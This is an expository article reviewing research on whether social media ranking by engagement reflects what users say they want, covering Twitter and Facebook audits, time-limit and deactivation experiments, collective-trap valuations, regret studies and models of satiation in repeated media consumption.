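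Facebook's test of ranking by predicted dismissals showed some agreement of this kind. Besides the rise in posts that users called worth their time and the fall in inflammatory content, the share of posts that users said helped them understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and the share they said led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. A single quirk of wording is unlikely to have produced all of these changes, but the three survey results may share errors because they all depend on what users report. Agreement is even weaker evidence when staff have picked a question because its answers match an existing score. It also doesn't rule out influence, since a feed that changed Bob's outlook could change his survey answers, his regrets and his limits together.

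Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use of purified preferences. Economists who need a tidy model can adjust inconsistent data to fit it, as long as they don't claim to have found what people really wanted. A company could likewise combine several surveys into one score and use it to compare versions of a feed, but it would have to defend the weight it gave each survey as its own choice.

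Process standards address influence more directly, because they judge a preference by how it came about. The philosopher John Christman argued in 1991 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on whether they would have resisted its development if they had paid attention to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions score changes in their own preferences as well as outcomes. This could distinguish the two cases that have the same mathematical form. Diana might welcome a trainer that changed her attitude to exercise, while Bob might object to a feed that changed his beliefs to keep him watching.

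Someone who comes to believe conspiracy theories through a feed might be grateful to it for showing him what he now takes to be the truth, so his approval could itself be a result of the feed's influence. Asking people in advance avoids this problem, as when someone chooses a chatbot that will challenge them, but people can't fully foresee how they will view a change once it has happened. A rule against deception would catch some of the influence that users later approve of, but applying it requires a judgement about which influence is acceptable, rather than a report of what the user endorses.

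A randomised comparison can at least show whether using a product changes how people judge it. Suppose 70% of people who have used a companion chatbot for three months approve of relying on one for company, compared with 40% of a randomly chosen group without access. Using the chatbot has then raised approval by about 30 percentage points. Some users may have discovered that it helps with loneliness, while others may have lost the habit of calling friends. The percentages would be the same either way, so telling these explanations apart would require looking at what happened during the three months.

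## Do people say they value what engagement ranking selects?

Researchers can test the camps against each other by showing people a mix of posts from ranked and unranked feeds and asking which they want to see. People should prefer the posts an algorithm chose by predicting their behaviour if behaviour is good evidence of what they want, but they may not if those predictions mostly reflect impulses. Smitha Milli, who had earlier tried to infer value from Twitter's "See less often" button, ran this test with a different team.

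### Ten ranked tweets and ten recent ones

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter. A yes scored 1, indifference 0 and a no −1.

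The paper reports differences in standard deviations (SD), which here measure how widely answers about the chronological tweets spread around their average. In an invented example, people say yes to 50 of every 100 chronological tweets, are indifferent to 30 and say no to 20. If yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, the average score is 0.3 and the SD is about 0.78. A rise of 0.06 SD would then be like five indifferent answers in 100 becoming yes, and a fall of 0.18 SD would be like 14 yes answers in 100 becoming indifferent.

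| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |

Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and contained more out-group animosity (hostility from one political side towards the other), both by 0.24 SD. After reading them, participants felt worse about the opposing side (by 0.17 SD) and a little better about their own (by 0.08 SD).

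Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety from ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had predicted that ranking would increase happiness and reduce the other three, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and pleasant posts should bring people back. A tweet that angers someone may still be welcome, since people may want to hear about an injustice. But readers also said they wanted fewer political tweets of the kind the algorithm chose.

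The overall result gives only modest support to the view that behaviour shows what people value. Twitter's algorithm could choose from a large pool of tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, yet its choices scored just 0.06 SD higher than a chronological list of tweets from followed accounts. By the earlier arithmetic, a predictor with a correlation of only 0.2 with people's answers would gain 0.53 SD over random posts by picking the top 1% of a pool. But tweets from followed accounts are not random, because people choose whom to follow, usually more deliberately than they linger on a tweet. The gap may therefore be small both because following is a good guide to what people want and because engagement is a poor one.

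Ranking did worse on political tweets but slightly better overall, so it must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better non-political tweets or by showing a mix of subjects that users preferred. Either way, a single figure for how well engagement tracks stated preference would hide the gap between politics and the rest of the feed.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats. Answering questions about roughly twenty tweets is tiring and unlike ordinary scrolling, though the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. They also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, in case readers misjudged an author's tone, and the results were in the same direction.

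A harder problem is that the audit captured one moment. If Twitter's algorithm had already led people to write angrier tweets or follow angrier accounts, the chronological list would contain more anger too. The comparison would then understate how much anger the algorithm adds over time.

### A timeline built from people's answers

The researchers also used the answers to simulate a third timeline. For each person, they kept the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty in the survey, breaking ties at random. This selection guarantees that people wanted these tweets more, so the useful result is how the content changed. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the simulated timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity, and its tweets left readers happier.

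Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opposing side remained about as common. If a Democrat's feed has three tweets attacking Democrats and three attacking Republicans, removing the first three halves the hostility but leaves only attacks on Republicans. Partisanship fell mainly because the timeline contained fewer tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between this timeline and Twitter's in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

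This result complicates using surveys to fix feeds. A person can sincerely say they don't want tweets from their opponents and still think, on reflection, that they ought to see some. The simulated timeline would then satisfy a stated preference that the person doesn't endorse. Someone else might still want no opponents in their feed after long reflection, and the timeline would give them what they endorse, regardless of its effect on public debate.

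The small pool may explain part of the result. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of it, so it may have held few civil tweets from the other side. A platform that could search millions of tweets might find more.

The three possible answers also left many ties. If someone says yes to 14 tweets out of 20, their answers rule out six, and the ten they see are picked at random from the other 14. In another version, the researchers broke ties by whether a tweet contained out-group animosity. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share from the reader's own side. The participants' answers were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the researchers' choice of tie-breaking rule.

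### Friends' posts on Facebook

A study of Facebook found the opposite pattern for a different kind of group. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, start from the idea that prejudice affects quick choices more than slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from quick choices will pick up prejudice that its users don't want. In their model, u is how much a person values a post and b is the strength of their bias when choosing. For posts by members of another group:

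chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−u × (1 − b)))

For posts by the person's own group, b is 0. Suppose two posts are both worth 1 to the reader, but only one is from their own group. The reader clicks on that post 73% of the time. If b is 0.1 when the reader chooses slowly, they click on the other post 71% of the time. If b is 0.5 when they scroll fast, they click on it 62% of the time. A feed that ranked by clicks would put the post from outside the group lower, although the reader values both equally.

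The researchers first tested this in the laboratory by asking 981 people to choose four films from a list recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested their race and gender. People who had plenty of time favoured recommendations from their own group by 1.4 percentage points, and people who had to hurry favoured them by 3.1. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

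A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. Own-group favouritism was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 with it, and neither was statistically significant. The algorithm trained on hurried choices still showed a larger bias than the one trained on unhurried choices, at 3.3 places against 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages away some of the noise in individual choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect. But the theory also predicts that hurrying makes people's own choices more biased, which did not happen in this experiment.

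For the Facebook audit, 662 American users shared their screens with interviewers over Zoom. They rated the posts by people that appeared among the first 60 in their News Feed from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see), while the interviewers noted each poster's apparent race. Facebook tended to rank posts higher when people wanted to see them more, so engagement and stated preference agreed to some extent. But among posts rated equally, those from friends of the user's own race ranked higher. Own-race posts in the bottom quarter of people's ratings appeared nearly as high as other posts in the second quarter. The researchers found the same kind of gap between Hindu and Muslim friends in India.

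The researchers found no detectable gap in People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests new friends. Users said they thought more carefully about whom to befriend than about which posts to react to, which fits the theory. But the two features differ in many other ways, and for suggested friends the researchers asked how familiar each person was, not how much the user wanted to see them.

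People may not admit to an interviewer that they prefer posts from their own race, but Agan and colleagues say that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 people they asked guessed it. The seven-point ratings are also imprecise. If people do want own-race friends' posts more, perhaps because those friends are closer, the ratings could miss some of that preference, which would then look like bias in the algorithm.

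### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

On Facebook, engagement ranking favoured the user's own group more than stated preferences did, but on Twitter, a timeline built from stated preferences showed fewer tweets from the other political side than engagement ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that the kind of group matters. Many people who scroll past posts by a friend of another race would disapprove of the habit if they noticed it, whereas people often choose a political side deliberately and stand by it. Wanting to avoid the other party could therefore be a considered preference that slow reflection wouldn't remove.

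The studies also defined groups differently. The Facebook study classified posts by who wrote them, so even a photo of a birthday cake could count as a post from another group. The Twitter study classified tweets by their own political leaning, so readers had something to disagree with. Anger can also keep people engaged with an opponent's tweet that they would rather not have seen, and a friend's birthday photo is unlikely to provoke that anger.

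In the model of a reflective and an impulsive system, taking impulse out of a feed therefore won't always make it fairer or calmer. Asking people what they want should help where prejudice comes from haste, but it could make their feeds narrower where they dislike another group after thinking about it.

### "Bad for the world"

Facebook's internal surveys asked users about harm to the world, not what they wanted for themselves. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad for the world, which alarmed some employees. This suggests that Facebook was spreading posts that many people disapproved of, but part of the pattern has a more innocent explanation. A post that reaches millions of people travels beyond its sympathetic audience, so a larger share of the people who see it will disagree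 with it.

Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and ranked those posts lower. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more of the objectionable content in people's feeds, but neither visits nor time spent fell, and the company approved it.

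The drop in visits is hard to explain if the demoted posts were only a temptation. In the two-system model, removing pure temptation should make people more willing to open the app. Perhaps users got something they valued from posts they considered bad for everyone else, as people do with malicious gossip. Or the posts may have prompted unplanned visits through notifications and links from friends.

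In a note that Facebook (2020) later recirculated, Zuckerberg similarly said that people engage more with borderline posts, even ones they say they dislike. He said this applied to news, revealing photographs, and offensive posts that fell just short of hate speech. He was explaining why Facebook would show such posts to fewer people even though this would reduce engagement in the short run, so he had little commercial reason to invent the problem.

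Some of this conflict may come from what counts as engagement. If 60 of the 100 comments on a post are complaints, a system that treats every comment as a good sign will spread the post, even though the people complaining clearly disliked it. Interpreting behaviour more accurately could fix that without a survey. The problem is harder when someone watches a video to the end and then says they disliked it, because nothing they did while watching showed that.

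### Newer feeds and newer experiments

All these findings concern older algorithms. Zuckerberg's note dates from 2018 and the "bad for the world" tests from 2020. Agan and colleagues published in January 2023, when News Feed still showed more posts from friends than it does now. The Twitter audit took place five months before the company became X.

X has since rebuilt its ranking. The code it released in January 2026 uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, adapted from its sister company xAI's Grok model. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* reports that this replaced the layers of hand-written filters in the 2023 code. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) describes a system that bases its scores entirely on the user's past interactions and aims to increase actions such as likes and reduce ones such as blocks.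 Because the new system still relies on behaviour, the problems found in the 2023 audit could persist, but we can't tell from its figures how large they are now.

More recently, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with people's personal values. According to *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the study found that the better the algorithm gets at reading a user's behaviour, the less the feed matches what that user cares about. But people may still want to see posts that clash with their values. For example, someone who prizes kindness may want to see a politician's cruel remark before deciding whether to vote for them.

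The largest recent experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to alter the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for months around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives meant to make users better informed or less hostile to the other party. Two of these only reordered posts. The others added news from reliable outlets, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or that both parties might like.

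On average, the five alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier ten-day experiment on X reduced the gap by 2.1 points by moving polarising posts down the feed.

People did not report better experiences, however. The researchers asked participants whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. An index combining their answers was 0.038 standard deviations worse with the altered feeds. If the scores followed bell curves, a random person with an altered feed would report a better experience than one with a normal feed about 49% of the time.

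Most of this small loss came from two of the five feeds. Adding news lowered the index by 0.068 SD, and challenging stereotypes lowered it by 0.064 SD. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced ones that users valued. A feed that only reordered posts, moving constructive ones up and toxic ones down, reduced partisan hostility with no significant loss on the index.

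The experiment shows that feeds designed by experts to be good for society can feel slightly worse to the people using them. It doesn't test ranking by stated preference, because none of the five feeds used participants' own answers to decide which posts they wanted. The final survey had 3,739 respondents, far fewer than had joined the experiment, though the researchers found no sign that people with altered feeds were more likely to drop out.

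The altered feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The rise on X shows that X's own ranking wasn't getting as much desktop use as it could. These results don't show that X users stayed longer while enjoying it less, because the fall of 0.038 SD in reported experience covers all three platforms together, and the people who spent more time on X may not be the ones who reported worse experiences.

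## Would people choose less use than their behaviour shows?

A decision to give up money for software that locks you out of an app after half an hour is harder to dismiss than a survey answer. Economists have run several experiments in which people restrict their own use or say how much money they would need to quit altogether. These choices show what people want when they plan ahead, which watch time and return visits can't reveal.

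### A bonus and a time limit

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) separates two reasons why people might use social media heavily. One is habit, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, where a person uses an app more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit alone need not be bad, since a person may use an app more because they have learned to find good things on it.

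The researchers recruited American adults in spring 2020 through advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media, and analysed the 1,933 who completed the study. Software on each person's Android phone timed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, this use averaged 153 minutes a day.

A random quarter of the participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from this use during one three-week period. They learned about the bonus three weeks beforehand. Separately, a random 60% of participants could set a daily time limit on any app that took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Depending on the version, people could extend the limit immediately, after a delay of 2 to 20 minutes, or not at all.

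If people's use doesn't return to normal once the bonus payments stop, that shows habit, because past use is influencing current use. Choosing to set limits shows a self-control problem, since someone who reliably sticks to their plans gains nothing by locking themselves out tomorrow.

| Three-week period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| Bonus announced but not yet in force | −5 minutes |
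| Bonus in force | −56 minutes |
| First period after it ended | −19 minutes |
| Second period after it ended | −12 minutes |

The bonus cut use by 39% while it was offered, and about a third of that reduction lasted through the next three weeks. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Limits were optional, but 89% of the people who could set them chose one tight enough to affect them at some point, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep access to the limits for three more weeks.

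The experiment also tested whether people foresee their own lapses, as the two-system model assumes. Participants with neither the bonus nor the limits predicted their future use well, underestimating it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. People also predicted the lasting effect of the bonus well, but they hardly acted on that knowledge. Someone who planned fully for habit would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day beforehand to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut theirs by about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period.

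### From 22 minutes to a third of all use

Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. That is about twice what the limits removed, because their model adds the habit that each lapse leaves behind. They start from the first three weeks of the limits, when use fell by 24.3 minutes a day, and treat this as the whole immediate effect of the problem. The long-run effect is then:

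long-run effect = immediate effect / (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the share of accumulated habit that carries over from one three-week period to the next, and λ is the extra use that each unit of habit causes. The way the bonus effect faded implies a ρ of about 0.3 and a λ of about 1.15. An extra minute a day in one period therefore adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next and 0.10 in the one after, and those added minutes also build habit. Including all of these effects in the model raises the 24.3 minutes to about 48.

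The effect of the limits shrank slightly over time, to 19 minutes a day by the last week, whereas the model predicted that it would grow as habits weakened. Allcott and colleagues suggest that motivation may have faded, or that habit may respond differently to payments than to limits. The 16% reduction was observed in the experiment, but the 31% figure is a forecast. It could also be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed the whole problem, although people often extended them.

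However, people sometimes have a good reason to extend a limit. Someone who set a 30-minute limit on Instagram might reach it just as a friend writes with bad news. The delays can help distinguish such cases from lapses, because people with a real need should be more likely to wait two minutes than people who are briefly tempted.

The researchers also estimated what the lapses cost people in dollars. A bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so a cut of 24.3 minutes corresponds to about $1.09 an hour. People therefore act in the moment as if an hour on these apps were worth $1.09 more than they thought when planning. By their earlier valuation, the loss on the extra minutes ranges from almost nothing to the full $1.09 an hour, and averages about half of that. This comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that people gave up for the limits.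 People lost a lot of time to lapses, but by their own valuation they had no especially good use for most of it.

### Whether participants were pleasing the researchers

People in a study about screen time may cut down because they think the researchers want them to. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect of the limits, since most people kept them for weeks after the last survey and many gave up money for them. But the researchers did steer people by asking how much time they would ideally spend on each app and then encouraging them to set matching limits. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the limits would have had a smaller effect.

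Before the experiment, only 5% of respondents used any app to limit their phone use. As with feed controls, this doesn't necessarily mean that people are content, because the tools on most phones are hard to find in the settings and easy to override. So neither 5% nor 89% measures how many people would endorse having a limit.

The sample was younger, more educated and more female than the US population. When the researchers reweighted it to match that population more closely, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew. Reweighting can't correct for other ways in which people who answer an advertisement for a study may differ from people who don't. The pandemic had also just begun, which left many participants with more free time than usual.

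Feeds have also changed since then, and people now spend much more of their time on short videos. *Can't Stop* (2026) examines interventions that gradually interrupt endless scrolling on short-video platforms, and how their effectiveness varies by context and person.

### What happens when people leave for a month

Deactivation experiments remove all of someone's use, including the parts they value, whereas a time limit removes the part they least want. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The 61% who would do it for less than $102 entered the experiment, and a random group of them received $102 to stay off.

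Deactivation freed up an average of an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media. Their scores on an index of wellbeing rose by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. People also knew less about recent news, but their political views became less polarised.

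The effects on later use were larger. Several weeks after the experiment, the people who had left reported using the Facebook app about 11 minutes (22%) less per day than the others. Nine weeks after it ended, 5% still had their accounts deactivated. About 80% said deactivation had been good for them. A broken habit could explain the lower use, but people may also have learned that they enjoyed life without Facebook more than they had expected. In that case, a mistaken belief would explain their earlier use without any lapse of self-control.

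A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election found smaller effects on wellbeing. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in partnership with Meta. A random 27% received $150 to stay off for six weeks, while the rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups took a break, so both knew the study was about leaving social media. This should reduce any difference between the groups caused by people saying what they think researchers want to hear.

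| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| New position of a person who started in the middle | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Reduction in daily use of the app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Reduction in total daily use of phone apps | 9 minutes | about 0 |

The average effect across both platforms and all three emotions was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.11 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

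Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by about 0.27 SD on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. These effects are small, but not negligible given that people mostly switched to other apps.

About three-quarters of the time that people saved on Facebook went to other apps, as did all of the time they saved on Instagram (last row of the table). The experiment therefore compares Facebook and Instagram with their replacements, such as TikTok and YouTube, and gives little evidence about the effect of spending the time offline. If the replacements were nearly as bad for people's moods, the measured effect would be small even if all the apps did harm. About half of the time saved by the time limits also went to other phone apps. The bonus did not detectably shift time to other phone apps, and the researchers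 don't know why the two differed.

Deactivation experiments also leave out the people most attached to a platform, because participants have to accept the payment offered for leaving it. In the 2020 experiment, fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. A person who feels better after six weeks away might still prefer twenty minutes a day to none, so these results can't show how much use people would choose.

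### What people ask to give up a platform

The prices people name for leaving seem to support the opposite conclusion. In the 2018 experiment, the median Facebook user wanted $100 to leave for four weeks and the average was $180, after adjustment to match American Facebook users. In 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers reported a lower median of roughly $48 for a month. Both studies used real payments, and exaggerating was pointless because a person's stated price determined whether they would accept an offer, not how large the offer was.

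These sums are compatible with the results on self-control because the two measure different things. Suppose a man spends an hour a day on Facebook. He greatly values the first twenty minutes, when he hears from his sister and checks his football club's page, but he would get more from going to bed than from the last twenty. He could reasonably ask for $100 to give up the whole hour and also pay $4 for a limit that cuts off the last part. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on their earlier experiment, that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to users.

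But these prices may be too high. People may ask more for a Facebook account because they already have it, as the students did with their mugs. The 2018 experiment also asked people before and after a four-week break how much they would want to be paid to stay off Facebook for another four weeks. Those who had left lowered their price by up to 14% compared with those who had kept using it, so most of the value remained after a month away.

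### When everyone would rather leave together

When people name a price for quitting a platform on their own, they also assume that everyone else stays. A student who deletes Instagram while her classmates keep it may miss party invitations and jokes, so she asks for a large sum to leave. Part of that sum compensates her for being left out, which wouldn't happen if her classmates quit too.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) used real stakes to ask college students who used TikTok and Instagram how much they would want to be paid to deactivate alone, and how they would value having everyone deactivate, themselves included. By the first measure, both platforms made users better off. Once the researchers counted the effects on people who don't use the platforms, welfare was negative. They call this a product market trap, in which active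 users of a platform would prefer it not to exist.

In the 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave alone for four weeks, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. The TikTok figures can be put on one scale, with a world where everyone has left at zero:

| Situation for a TikTok user | Value |
|---|---|
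| Everyone has left, including the user | 0 |
| Everyone stays, including the user | −$28 |
| Everyone else stays and the user leaves | −$87 |

Joining is worth $59 to this student once the others are on TikTok, because it takes her from −$87 to −$28. A company that measured only the $59 would conclude that TikTok was making her better off. The −$87 is a rough estimate because it combines a price for giving something up with an offer to pay, and the mug experiment shows that people can value the same thing differently in these two cases. College students may also feel more left out than older users would.

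The trap doesn't require a lapse of self-control. The student may think carefully about her use and decide that it is right for her in the circumstances. Her behaviour then matches her endorsed preference for her own use, even though she would pay to change the circumstances. A time limit wouldn't help her, nor would better predictions of which videos she will endorse.

Traps and lapses can make each other worse. If one student's late-night posting makes it harder for her friends to stay away, her lapse may increase their use too. The 31% estimate omits this effect because the model treats each person's use separately.

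### Which minutes people regret

Time limits and prices don't show which activities people regret, so researchers match records of phone use with judgements people make shortly afterwards. In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) logged which features 29 Android users opened in Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk over a week, asked them about regret during that week, and interviewed them later.

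Different features of the same app led to regret in different ways. Recommendations placed next to a feature that people use on purpose distracted them from what they had come to do, as when someone opened Instagram's search page to look for something and noticed the suggested posts. Feeds of short recommended items, such as Facebook's videos, kept people watching for "just a bit more" until they had stayed much longer than they meant to, a pattern that closely resembles moreishness.

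*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) reports a similar study of 17 Android users, based on 34,313 screenshots that a language model helped to classify. Participants regretted social media more than other phone use, and they regretted unintended use most. In the larger experiment with bonuses and limits, people on average wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook, slightly more on music and podcasts, and the same amount on email, news and maps. People seem to object mainly to use they didn't intend, which total phone minutes don't separate from intended use.

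This suggests that platforms could use data they already have to compare what a person opened the app to do, such as answering a message, with what they spent most of the visit doing. Twenty minutes of videos would count for less if the visit began with a message than if the person had gone straight to the videos. The rule would sometimes be wrong, since people can be glad of things they weren't looking for, but it would detect when people ended up doing something other than what they came to do, which a count of minutes misses.

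The evidence on regret is weaker than the evidence from limits and payments. Studies of 29 and 17 people can find patterns but can't establish how common they are. Asking people several times a day whether they regret using their phones may also prompt them to report regret they hadn't felt. Participants in the study by Cho and colleagues judged their use partly by what else they could have done. The same video may therefore cause regret the night before an exam but none on a Sunday afternoon, so a feed trained to avoid videos people regretted could be picking up differences in their schedules rather than in the videos.

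### People who see no conflict

Many people show little sign of wanting to use their phones less. Before the experiment with bonuses and limits began, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Those who said they used them too much wanted to cut down by 34% on average. The estimated effect of self-control problems was more than 100 minutes a day for 13% of people and less than 10 minutes for roughly a quarter (26% in the 2021 paper and 22% in the 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues).

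The limits and the bonus improved people's own reports about their phone use two to three times as much among those who had most wanted to cut down beforehand. Offering the limits to everyone therefore mostly helped people who wanted to use their phones less, without the platform having to decide who had a problem. It also means that an extra half hour on an app can be time that one person endorses and another would rather have avoided.

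The brief also suggests judging each feature by whether it makes people want to allow themselves more of an app in future or restrict it, since both kinds of feature increase the time people spend. If viewers deciding a day ahead chose to turn autoplay off, that would be evidence that it makes them want to restrict the app, however much they watched while it was on. Courts face a similar question. In March 2026, the jury in the Los Angeles trial at which Zuckerberg had testified found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

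That case concerned a young user, whereas the experiment with bonuses and limits included only adults. Allcott and colleagues suggest that teenagers may form habits more easily and notice their own lapses less. They may also not have settled views yet about how much social media is good for them. If so, teenagers might show little interest in time limits even where their problems are worse than adults', and a test that relies on people asking for restrictions would miss those problems.

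## What repetition does to enjoyment of media

How much people enjoy a video can depend on what they have just watched. Someone who likes cooking videos may love the first one of the evening and barely care about the ninth, even though each counts as one view.

Research on repetition covers repeating an item (playing one song forty times), repeating a kind of item (watching ten different dance videos in a row), and returning to a platform (opening the same app every day for new material). Evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the others. A person can tire of a song, or even a whole genre, and still open the music app every morning to look for something else. Products also differ in which types of repetition they involve. Music services depend heavily on repeated songs, while X's feed filters out posts the viewer has already seen, so its users mostly repeat kinds of post rather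 than individual posts.

### Why liking can rise before it falls

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people come to like things more just by encountering them repeatedly, which he called the mere exposure effect. He showed participants nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers' faces, some up to 25 times. They gave higher ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Matthew Montoya and colleagues combined many such experiments in 2017 and found that liking tends to rise over the early exposures and fall later.

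On the rising half of the curve, repetition increases liking, so a feed can shape what people want as well as discover it. Suppose a music service plays song A to a listener ten times and never plays song B. The listener may end up sincerely preferring A, but might have preferred B if the service had played that one instead. Play counts and survey answers would both favour A, and both would partly reflect the service's choice of what to play.

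Psychologists call the drop in enjoyment with repeated exposure hedonic decline. In *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, Galak and Redden (2018) review the evidence that repetition typically reduces enjoyment, and group the causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflections on their own consumption. Feeling full after a meal is an example of bodily feedback. For songs and videos, the other two causes probably matter more, as when someone enjoys a tune less because they notice how often they have heard it.

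These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zajonc used unfamiliar things that people had no strong feelings about, while many experiments on decline start with a game or video that people already enjoy. Someone may therefore come to like a new song more with repetition, while an old favourite has little room to improve. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily, or drops quickly. A service that assumed everyone followed the average curve would stop playing songs too early for some listeners and bore others.

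People also tend to underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an experience. O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In three of them, participants first visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again and enjoyed it more than the first group had predicted. This is compatible with hedonic decline, because enjoyment can fall the second time and still exceed the prediction. According to *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*, an article from O'Brien's business school, Chicago Booth, people who imagine a repeat just replay the same experience in their minds. A real second viewing can reveal details they missed.

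People who answer a survey about what they want to see in future are making this kind of forecast. Someone who has just finished a film may say they don't want to see it again and be wrong. If they then watch it every winter, their behaviour is probably better evidence of what they enjoy than their answer.

### A model in which enjoyment recovers

Satiation is the fall in enjoyment of something through recent repeated consumption, which recovers after a break. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, describe it mathematically. The "bandits" are slot machines, after a classic problem in which a player must keep choosing between machines without knowing how well each one pays. Here the machines are songs or kinds of video, and the payment is the user's enjoyment:

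enjoyment = b − λ × s

satiation at the next step = γ × (s + 1) after a play, or γ × s without one

The base level, b, is how much a person enjoys the song when it is fresh. Satiation, s, starts at zero, and the weight λ sets how strongly satiation reduces enjoyment. The decay factor γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. The full model also adds random noise to satiation.

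Suppose that b is 10, λ is 2 and γ is 0.5 for each song. One listener plays the same song at every step, while another alternates between two songs.

| Step | Plays counted so far | Enjoyment, same song every time | Enjoyment, two songs alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.25 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.13 | 9.38 |
| Eventually | one more each step | 8 | 9.33 |

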